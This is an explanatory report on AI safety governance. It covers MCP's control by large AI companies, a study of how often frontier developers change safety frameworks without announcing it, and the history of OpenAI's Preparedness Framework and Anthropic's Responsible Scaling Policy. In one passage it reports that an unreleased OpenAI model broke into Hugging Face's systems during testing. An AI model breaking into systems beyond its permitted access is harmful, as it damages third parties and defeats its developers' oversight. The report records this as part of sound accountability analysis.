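Only the lead maintainers may propose changes to these rules. Each of MCP's leaders works for one of the eight companies that hold the AAIF's top membership tier, platinum: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each of these companies has a seat on the AAIF's technical committee and on its governing board, which controls the budget. The next tier of members shares one board seat, and everyone else has none. The charter caps platinum membership at eight, and for the first three years Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto any amendment to the charter.

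Bucknall and colleagues don't accuse anyone of abusing this power. They acknowledge that a small group might be able to impose security improvements faster than a large one, and that the IETF is less open in practice than its rules suggest. The most influential tenth of its contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. Critics of MCP could in theory copy it and develop their own version, but the companies most able to support a rival already back MCP.

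The wording of the consent clauses so far gives little support to the worry. MCP's small group has kept the clauses for two years, while the IETF, whose process is open, dropped its rule against third-party cookies. But that open process had also produced the rule, after one participant, Koen Holtman, argued for it. Anyone can propose capitalising the "must" in MCP's consent clause if a working group or the core maintainers agree to sponsor the idea. Employees of companies that sell AI agents would then decide whether to accept it.

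## How often AI developers change safety frameworks without saying so

MCP's main consent clauses have kept their wording for two years. Some of the companies that oversee MCP, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have been much quicker to change their promises about their own most powerful models. Zhu compared successive versions of those promises and found that the developers clearly identified only about a third of the material changes in their own accounts of the updates. For another third, readers could tell which subject had changed but not how. The developers didn't mention the rest.

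### What the frameworks promise

A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test its models for, which results would count as a warning, and what the developer will do in response. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements they share include conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policy. Twelve developers have published frameworks, most of them since the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in May 2024.

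The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a typical structure. It deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and tracks three abilities that could cause it: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI then promises not to release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones.

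Suppose a developer promises to take certain measures when a model reaches a threshold. It can weaken that promise by raising the threshold so that fewer models reach it, or by reducing the measures it has to take when one does.

### How Zhu compared the versions

Zhu collected 43 framework texts from the twelve developers, along with nine companion documents and every account the developers gave of their revisions. Seven developers had published more than one labelled version by September 2026, for a total of 19 revisions. Zhu's main analysis traces twelve of these revisions. Five of the other seven came with a redline, so none of their changes could be silent.

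The comparison has four steps:

1. List every commitment in the old version. A sentence counts if the developer is its subject and it promises or describes a practice.
2. Find the passage in the new version that governs the same thing, even if it has moved to another section.
3. Decide whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment, and then look for new commitments with no predecessor.
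4. For each material change, read only the developer's account of the revision and ask whether it would tell a reader that this commitment had changed in this direction.

The resulting table has 710 rows, each with the wording from both versions. To decide whether a change is material, Zhu checks six aspects of the commitment, including its scope and strength, all of which changed in the photo-storage example. For example, one developer replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", which changes the responsible party. In another case, a promise that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" (attacks by testers) became "may be updated if deemed necessary". This weakens the promise and drops the testing.

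Each material change then gets one of three labels. It is *announced* if the account identifies the commitment, or a recognisable group of commitments, and gives the direction of the change. It is *partly announced* if the account identifies the commitment or group without giving the direction, and *silent* if the account does neither. xAI published no account of any revision, so the rates exclude its changes.

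There are two rates because partial announcements are hard to classify. The strict rate counts them as silent and the lenient rate doesn't. In OpenAI's revision, Zhu found 42 material changes, of which OpenAI announced 18 and partly announced 14, leaving 10 silent:

```
strict rate  = (partly announced + silent) / material changes
             = (14 + 10) / 42 = 57%

lenient rate = silent / material changes
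             = 10 / 42 = 24%
```

### What OpenAI's list of twelve changes left out

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, which it called a beta, in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. An appendix to the new version lists twelve "key changes". Of the 42 material changes, ten added new commitments and 32 changed existing ones. Zhu classifies 30 of those 32 as weakenings.

A footnote contains one change that is missing from the list. It covers models that OpenAI makes from an existing model by training a smaller model on its answers (distilling), giving it extra training (fine-tuning), or storing its numbers less precisely to save memory (quantizing). If the original model was below the High threshold, the new one "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly.

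The list also omits a change to outside testing. In the beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The clause in version 2 doesn't mention governments, and it says OpenAI will work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

Other changes are easy to find. The framework no longer covers the risk of AI persuading or manipulating people (item 4), and OpenAI is giving less priority to safety drills (item 10). Under item 11, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

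Zhu counts the rival clause as announced, but item 11 alone doesn't suggest that OpenAI might lower its own safeguards. It describes an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards and reinforcing responsible practices across the industry". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes the company saying more plainly that "we may adjust our requirements."

Goldman and Kahn also report that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI no longer had to test fine-tuned models for safety. He accused the company of "quietly reducing" what it had promised, but said he was "overall happy" to see the update, which had probably taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required. Most of the other critics in the article objected to the removal of persuasion or to the clause about rivals, both of which OpenAI had announced. The fine-tuning change may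 have drawn less attention because OpenAI left it off the list of changes.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered Adler directly, but it might point to the reasons it gave for the update. It was releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up, with deeper studies from time to time. Repeating every test on each small variant of a model already judged safe would be slow, and the framework still covers distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But OpenAI may need to run the tests to discover an unexpected increase. A need for faster testing also doesn't explain why OpenAI left the new rule off its list of changes.

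The number of weakenings doesn't measure the quality of the framework as a whole. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reviewer thought the new version was clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on the danger that a model used inside the company might act against its developer's wishes. But the reviewer concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't state how certain OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

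### OpenAI's framework in 2026

OpenAI hasn't replaced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, but it has added other documents alongside it. In May 2026 it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while calling the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

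During testing that summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the older framework and promised to "evolve" it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite.

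OpenAI had already paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also began requiring closer monitoring whenever it trained or tested its more capable models with tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody had been running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated the model.

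In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. In version 2 of its safety framework, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when Astra reached it. Zhu ranks "expect" as weaker than "will".

It's harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. Some Astra training and testing continued under stricter security while other work stayed paused. The framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and it let OpenAI decide what was adequate.

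Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for written, evidence-based arguments about the risk of a training run. OpenAI was still developing a framework to formalize them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards from training through to release. Version 3 of the Preparedness Framework does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

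Many of these measures add protection. But OpenAI has announced them in blog posts, and a later post can change them without listing the differences. Anyone who wants to know what the company currently promises has to piece it together from at least five documents.

### The results for all developers

OpenAI's strict rate was among the lowest of the eight revisions for which a developer published an account. The figures below are Zhu's:

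| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
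| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| **All eight** | **392** | **140** | **134** | **118** | **64%** | **30%** |

Developers were least open about governance, such as who reviews a decision (a strict rate of 78%), and most open about which risks they would test for (46%).

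Longer accounts weren't much better than short ones. The strict rate was 61% for revisions with an itemised list and 70% for those explained in ordinary prose, but with so few revisions the gap could be chance. The rate also tended to fall as the number of items rose. Yet Microsoft and Google DeepMind each published six items, for revisions of similar size, and are at opposite ends of the table.

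A redline, which marks every edit to the text, avoids the problem of unannounced changes. Zhu checked one redlined revision, from Anthropic, in full. The redline marked all five material changes, while the accompanying lists clearly identified only three.

### Which changes developers announce

Across all twelve revisions, including xAI's, Zhu classed 75% of the material changes to existing commitments as weakenings, including removals and relocations. The figure falls to 70% without the changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment.

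The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of them from Meta's 2026 revision. If they are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes, so the frameworks didn't lose three promises for every one they gained. But a new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for weakening an old one. For instance, a promise to publish another report wouldn't replace a promise to let outsiders test the model.

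Developers were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings on the strict reading, with 70% of weakenings silent compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The two readings differ because of the partial announcements, which mention the subject of a change but not its direction. Developers made these for 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. They mentioned the subject about equally often for both, but gave the direction less often for weakenings.

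One of two explanations Zhu considers comes from a study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which described how specialisation can keep everyone in an organisation from seeing its small deviations as a whole. The people who write a changelog may likewise know which changes they intended and miss the others. That would explain why changelogs leave out some changes, but not why more of the omitted changes weaken commitments than strengthen them.

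The other explanation is that organisations tend to tell outsiders more about their good practices than their unflattering ones. Zhu finds that this fits the results better but doesn't infer intent, since the writers may just be keener to describe what is new. The lenient figures suggest that the difference comes from vague wording rather than outright omission, and a writer could be vague in order to sound neutral, without trying to hide anything.

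### Examples from five other developers

| Developer and later version | Earlier text | Later text | The developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, June 2026 | Before deployment, a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK | General risk criteria with "a margin of security" and no figure | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | It had "sharpened" its definitions |
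| Meta, April 2026 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | Gives both phrases |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | A discussion of possible improvements every six months | The same discussion at least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" |
| Naver, July 2026 | Evaluation every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Assessment before launch and evaluation afterwards, without the old trigger | It replaced a single performance-based criterion with several others |

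xAI's old limit was generous, since a model could be dishonest in almost half the cases and still pass. But outsiders with access to the model could have run the test and compared the result with the promise. They can't do that with a general statement about acceptable risk.

Google DeepMind's sentence defines a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. By Zhu's convention, "e.g. 2x" is only an illustration, so the clearer loss is the fixed period for comparison. "Historical rates" could include the faster progress of later years, and AI would then have to speed up research more to reach the threshold. The later version also narrows "can or has been used" to "has been used", so a model able to accelerate research no longer counts until someone has used it to do so.

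Meta's changelog clearly shows the change by printing the old and new rules in a single line. The rule may have weakened less than that line suggests. The old text already required Meta to reduce the risk of such a model to a moderate level, and the new text adds that Meta needs "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards can withstand attacks. Zhu labels the change as mixed.

Microsoft's entry is accurate but incomplete. A reader would learn that the schedule had changed and roughly why, but not that the discussions could now happen half as often.

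### New files under old version numbers

All these revisions came with a new version number or date, but Zhu also found nine cases where a developer replaced a document without changing either. Most of the differences were trivial. For example, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft repaired broken characters.

The exception was Meta's version 1.1, published in February 2025. By late March, a different file had the same version number, with two material changes. Meta had narrowed the scope from models that would match or exceed the most advanced ones to only those that would exceed them. It had also changed what would stop a release, from a model's contribution to "a catastrophic outcome" to its contribution to "a threat scenario". The rates above are based on comparisons of labelled versions, so they don't include changes made without a new version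 number.

### How reliable the figures are

One of Anthropic's Claude models first coded all 710 rows. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and making one correction. As a test, other runs of the same model, and later two different Claude models, repeated all or part of the coding. No person other than Zhu coded any rows independently.

This arrangement has a weakness, because Anthropic makes Claude, and 165 of the 392 changes with an account come from Anthropic's two revisions. The overall result doesn't depend on those revisions, though, since the strict rate would be 66% without them.

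The two other Claude models each coded a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's codes on whether a change was material, but 0.59 and 0.60 on whether it was announced, partly announced or silent. The latter scores are below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions.

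Nearly all the disagreements were between "announced" and "partly announced", the distinction that determines the strict rate. The effect on that rate was small. For the sample, the two models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, and Zhu's gave 58%.

The lenient rate is less certain than that comparison suggests. It was 53% until Zhu re-examined 249 disputed rows and settled how specific a mention had to be to count as a partial announcement. Many changes then moved from "silent" to "partly announced", and after a final check the lenient rate was 30%. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The new rule is reasonable, but readers who apply a different one could get a very different lenient rate.

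The comparison also covers only eight revisions. The standard test that Zhu used gives a probability of about 2% that a gap as large as 70% against 52% would arise by chance, but it treats every change as independent. Changes in the same revision usually aren't independent, because the same people describe them. The gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but four of those seven have four or fewer strengthenings, and OpenAI's has only two.

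The rate also depends on the unit counted. A company can describe three related changes in one sentence, so counting individual commitments may be too harsh. When Zhu instead counted whole sections of a framework, and treated a section as announced if the company's account clearly identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49%. Even by this more generous count, about half the changed sections had no clear announcement.

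Nobody has made the same count for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. Internet standards have similar gaps. For example, the IETF's list of changes for IPv6 left out the downgrade of one part of IPsec.

### Learning or weakening

Zhu's rates measure whether readers could find out about a change, not whether the change was a good idea. Developers revise frameworks partly because they learn more about the risks, and a promise that made sense in 2023 may be useless or harmful a few years later. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They argue that unless developers provide changelogs and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish "legitimate adaptation from weakening of commitments".

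Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

These scores and Zhu's rates measure different things. A developer could raise its score by adding several good commitments while dropping an important one without saying so, and a reader who saw only the new score would think the framework had improved.

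Zhu proposes a legal duty to list every material change and its direction. Readers could use this list to find the changes, but they would still have to judge the reasons for them. For example, OpenAI explained giving safety drills less priority by calling continuous testing a "more durable approach". To judge whether continuous testing protects people as well, readers would need to know how much risk remains under each method.

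Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers make that judgment easier by stating the greatest risk they are willing to accept, as a probability and severity of harm. Readers could then check whether a revised safeguard keeps the risk below that limit, and would also see if the developer raised the limit itself. Every developer scored below 25% on the criteria for setting such limits.

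## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: the commitment to pause

Zhu's rates give a promise about meeting schedules the same weight as a promise to stop training. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It softened that promise in 2024 without listing the change. In February 2026 it replaced it with a conditional one and explained why at length. Nine months later, its chief executive announced that the company had delayed a training run anyway.

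### The promise in nine versions

The RSP originally sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was for the models of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that could, for instance, help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Such models needed stronger defences against misuse and against theft of their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. If Anthropic could build the next model but couldn't yet protect it, the company would have to wait.

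Zhu quotes the older wording, and Anthropic lists all nine versions on its website:

| Version | In force from | What Anthropic would do if safeguards fell behind | Anthropic's account of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | Doesn't mention it |
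| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | No reported change; 2.2 has "we will pause training" for one situation | Nothing to report |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Explains it at length |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic remains free to pause | Calls it a clarification |
| 3.2 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | No reported change | Nothing to report |

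### From a pause to interim measures

Under the 2023 wording, Anthropic had to wait until the required safeguards were in place. From October 2024, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve temporary measures that were "faster or simpler to implement" than the ASL-3 safeguards, as long as they gave the same level of assurance. The public loses nothing if the temporary measures are as good, but both of the people making that judgment work for the company that wants to use the model.

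Zhu classes this as a silent weakening. It was one of only 12 changes, out of 79 in that revision, that Anthropic's account didn't mention at all. The account was otherwise detailed. It listed eleven items and reported some losses, such as the ASL-2 security standard no longer requiring protection against certain attacks. Anthropic also described four ways it had fallen short of its policy, including finishing a round of tests three days late, which it addressed by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

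Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reprints the changelog entry for version 2.0, in which Anthropic begins by stating that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Someone who read that had no reason to check whether the commitment to pause had changed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, still opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without sufficient safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) open the same way. Version 2.2 also has a rule for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If a model proved as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Anthropic's accounts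 of the changes in 2.1 and 2.2 don't list this rule as an addition, so it was probably in 2.0 as well.

The general promise to pause had therefore become narrower, and Anthropic could use temporary measures in other cases. "Maintaining our commitment" fairly summarized the policy's aim but concealed a change in what Anthropic had to do.

### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic changed two related promises in spring 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with ASL-3 safeguards.

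The first was a promise to plan ahead. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it would "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and so on for later levels. This would have kept it from reaching a dangerous level before deciding on the next set of precautions. Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped the promise. The changelog explained that keeping it "would add unnecessary complexity", because dangerous abilities don't naturally come in discrete levels. Anthropic would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic's web page on the policy reports the new promise without mentioning the old one, so someone who read only that page would not learn that a promise had been dropped.

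Claude Opus 4 came out seven weeks later, on 22 May. Critics complained that Anthropic had abandoned one of its earliest promises just when it would have come due. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated. The company added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4, though it no longer had the detailed warning-sign tests covered by the original promise. Anthropic could also argue that the old deadline hadn't arrived, because it had applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, without determining that the model needed them.

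Anthropic never defined ASL-4 in full. It had found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and in version 3.0 it stopped specifying them and asked instead for a strong argument that a model is safe.

The other change concerned theft by insiders. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly employees working for a capable foreign government, from the threats it covered. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote in version 2.2 to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Critics called this a quiet weakening just before the standard first applied to a released model.

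The change is hard to call quiet, because Anthropic published a redline, a changelog entry and a note on its website, and gave its reasons. It argued that a biological catastrophe of the relevant kind would require many people to have access to an unguarded model. It considered a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, a likelier route to that access than theft of the model's weights, which few employees could steal anyway.

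The argument has a gap, since one insider who posted the weights online would give many people a model without safeguards. But outsiders can at least examine it as an argument about risk. Anthropic didn't explain the timing, and a company that narrows a standard days before having to meet it will look as if it couldn't have met the old one, whether or not that is true.

### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

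When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it wrote that parts of its original plan hadn't worked. It had hoped that its thresholds would produce agreement about when AI had become dangerous, and that governments would then act. Instead, the test results were unclear. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also produced ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Meanwhile, US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

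Anthropic also doubted that it could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that stopping the most capable hacking institutions is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic's main argument in its new policy is that if one company stops and the others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. People are exposed to the combined risk from every developer, so a company that reduces its own share by stopping could still raise the total. In version 3.0, Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole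 industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone.

Anthropic took on new duties in the same revision. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and acknowledge there when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models add as much. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must both approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not "hard commitments".

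### When Anthropic would still have to wait

The surviving promises to delay are in an appendix to version 3.0 and concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
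| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good overall |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, though not necessarily a delay |

If Anthropic is three months ahead of a competitor with poor safeguards, the first promise probably doesn't apply because the competitor will soon catch up, and the second doesn't apply because the competitor's safeguards are poor. The policy therefore no longer requires a delay in a race that Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still lists the appendix in its table of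 contents.

Readers of version 3.0 had asked for clearer language, and version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate. In Bradner's terms, though, the commitment to pause had changed from a MUST to a MAY, and a company can stop work whether or not its own policy says so.

### Objections to the new position

Anthropic's own history gives some reason to doubt that a pause would influence no one else, as the argument about pausing alone assumes. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the rest. If competitors adopt a promise because Anthropic made it, they may also feel less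 need to keep it once Anthropic gives it up.

By February 2026, however, some competitors had already made similar changes. OpenAI had added its clause about rivals in April 2025, and Zhu notes that in September 2025 Google DeepMind began to allow comparisons with competitors to inform its decisions about releasing models. Anthropic could reasonably say that competitors were no longer following its example on this point. Each company's exception also makes the next one easier to justify.

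Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that pausing simply gives away a lead. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an international deal. If negotiations failed, developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The proposal requires action by far more than one company, so it doesn't show that Anthropic should have kept its promise. It does suggest that there are options besides stopping alone forever and carrying on.

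Another objection is that Anthropic itself judges its lead, its competitors' precautions and the strength of its safety arguments. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress across the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded by asking whether AI companies should be allowed to regulate themselves, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic partly agrees with Karpf. It says in Version 3.0 that outside bodies, ideally backed by governments, should judge developers' safety arguments, but it remains the judge of its own until such bodies exist.

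### What the long explanation left out

Anthropic clearly announced the end of its commitment to pause unilaterally, but it didn't announce all the other changes as clearly. Zhu traced 69 commitments in version 2.2 and found that 60 had changed materially in version 3.0. Anthropic had weakened, removed or relocated 56 of them and strengthened four. It also made 26 new commitments. Anthropic's account of the changes was by far the longest of the eight that Zhu measured, but Anthropic didn't fully identify 58 of these 86 material changes in it, including 27 that it didn't identify at all.

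Even some of the 28 removals that count as announced were hard to find. Version 2.2 contained the sentence "In the security context, we will delete model weights", and nothing in version 3.0 replaces it. Anthropic's post never mentions deleting weights. Zhu counts the removal as announced because Anthropic wrote in the post that it was making its unilateral commitments more "realistic", and this was one of them.

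Anthropic only partly announced one of the changes, which affected when it had to reassess a model thoroughly. The old policy required this after a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute", a measure of how much computation and better methods had gone into training, or after six months of further improvements. The post gives the new schedule for Risk Reports but doesn't mention that the fourfold trigger is gone. That trigger could have required an early assessment of a model that improved very quickly. Anthropic had also promised to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards but whose thresholds were still unclear, and it dropped the list without announcing it.

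In the policy's changelog entry for 3.0, Anthropic only calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the post for a summary. Yet in the same document, Anthropic promises that when it updates the policy it "will record the differences from the prior draft in the Change Log".

### The audit promise that moved

Some of what Anthropic removed from the RSP has a counterpart in its Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025. Anthropic uses the framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and with other regulations, while the RSP remains its voluntary policy.

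The clearest example is security audits. In version 2.2, Anthropic committed to planning audits of its security programme and sharing the findings with management. It expected these to include independent checks of its risk assessments, an audit of a sample of its security controls and regular tests by renowned outside experts. The matching passage Zhu found in the compliance framework says that controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed", and mentions outside risk assessments and simulated attacks, but not auditing a sample of controls or reporting to management. The announcement of version 3.0 mentions the compliance framework once, as a way of meeting government requirements, and doesn't connect it with audits.

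Moving a promise into a legal compliance document could strengthen it, because a regulator might take an interest in it. But outsiders can't follow its history there. The compliance framework's changelog lists four versions, and by the time of Zhu's study Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the website that hosted them. On 2 March 2026, six days after RSP 3.0 took effect, Anthropic revised the risk levels in all four of the framework's categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Outsiders can't compare the texts to see whether Anthropic raised or lowered the levels.

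Because of the withdrawal, Zhu had only the July 2026 version of the compliance framework to compare with. The public texts therefore don't show whether the audit promise was already in the framework when it was removed from the RSP in February. The promise may have appeared in no public document for several months. By contrast, every version of the RSP is still on Anthropic's website.

### What the redlines add

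Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight RSP revisions, and no other developer in Zhu's study publishes them. It didn't publish one for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. A redline would have consisted largely of crossed-out pages followed by new ones, so a list of the 60 altered commitments would have been more useful.

For smaller revisions, redlines show changes that a summary leaves out. Anthropic said version 3.1 made two minor clarifications, neither of which significantly changed the substance, plus "smaller edits for style and clarity". One defined the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old wording could have meant doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate of progress, and Anthropic chose the rate of progress. That is probably the higher bar, since researchers who get twice as much done may still have to wait for computing power.

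Zhu checked the redline of this revision in full. Six of the 15 marked passages were editorial, and the other nine produced the five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. Anthropic's summaries don't clearly identify two of these changes. One altered how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, which the changelog mentions without saying whether the change strengthened or weakened the policy. The other altered the comparison that decides when a model used only inside Anthropic must appear in a Risk Report, and neither summary mentions it. The redline shows both changes but doesn't state whether they strengthened or weakened the policy.

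Later summaries mix precise entries with vague ones. For version 3.4, Anthropic reported that it now had to share complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all regular-clearance staff. But in versions 3.3 and 3.4 it also revised two danger thresholds "to better track the threat model of concern", and a reader needs the redline to find out whether it raised or lowered them.

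### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

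*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

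Anthropic held back a larger model because its precautions weren't ready, which is close to what the 2023 policy had promised. The current policy doesn't seem to have required this. Constantin reports that Anthropic had said weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, so the appendix on delays may have been relevant. But the appendix's first promise depends on a clear lead, and Amodei wrote that US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". He described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral.

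When Anthropic gave up the unilateral promise in February, it wrote that the situation of one developer pausing while others went ahead "has not yet arisen". The promise had been in writing for two and a half years, apparently without any occasion to keep it. Nine months after removing it, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a training run, so a prediction of its behaviour based only on the policy's text would have been wrong.

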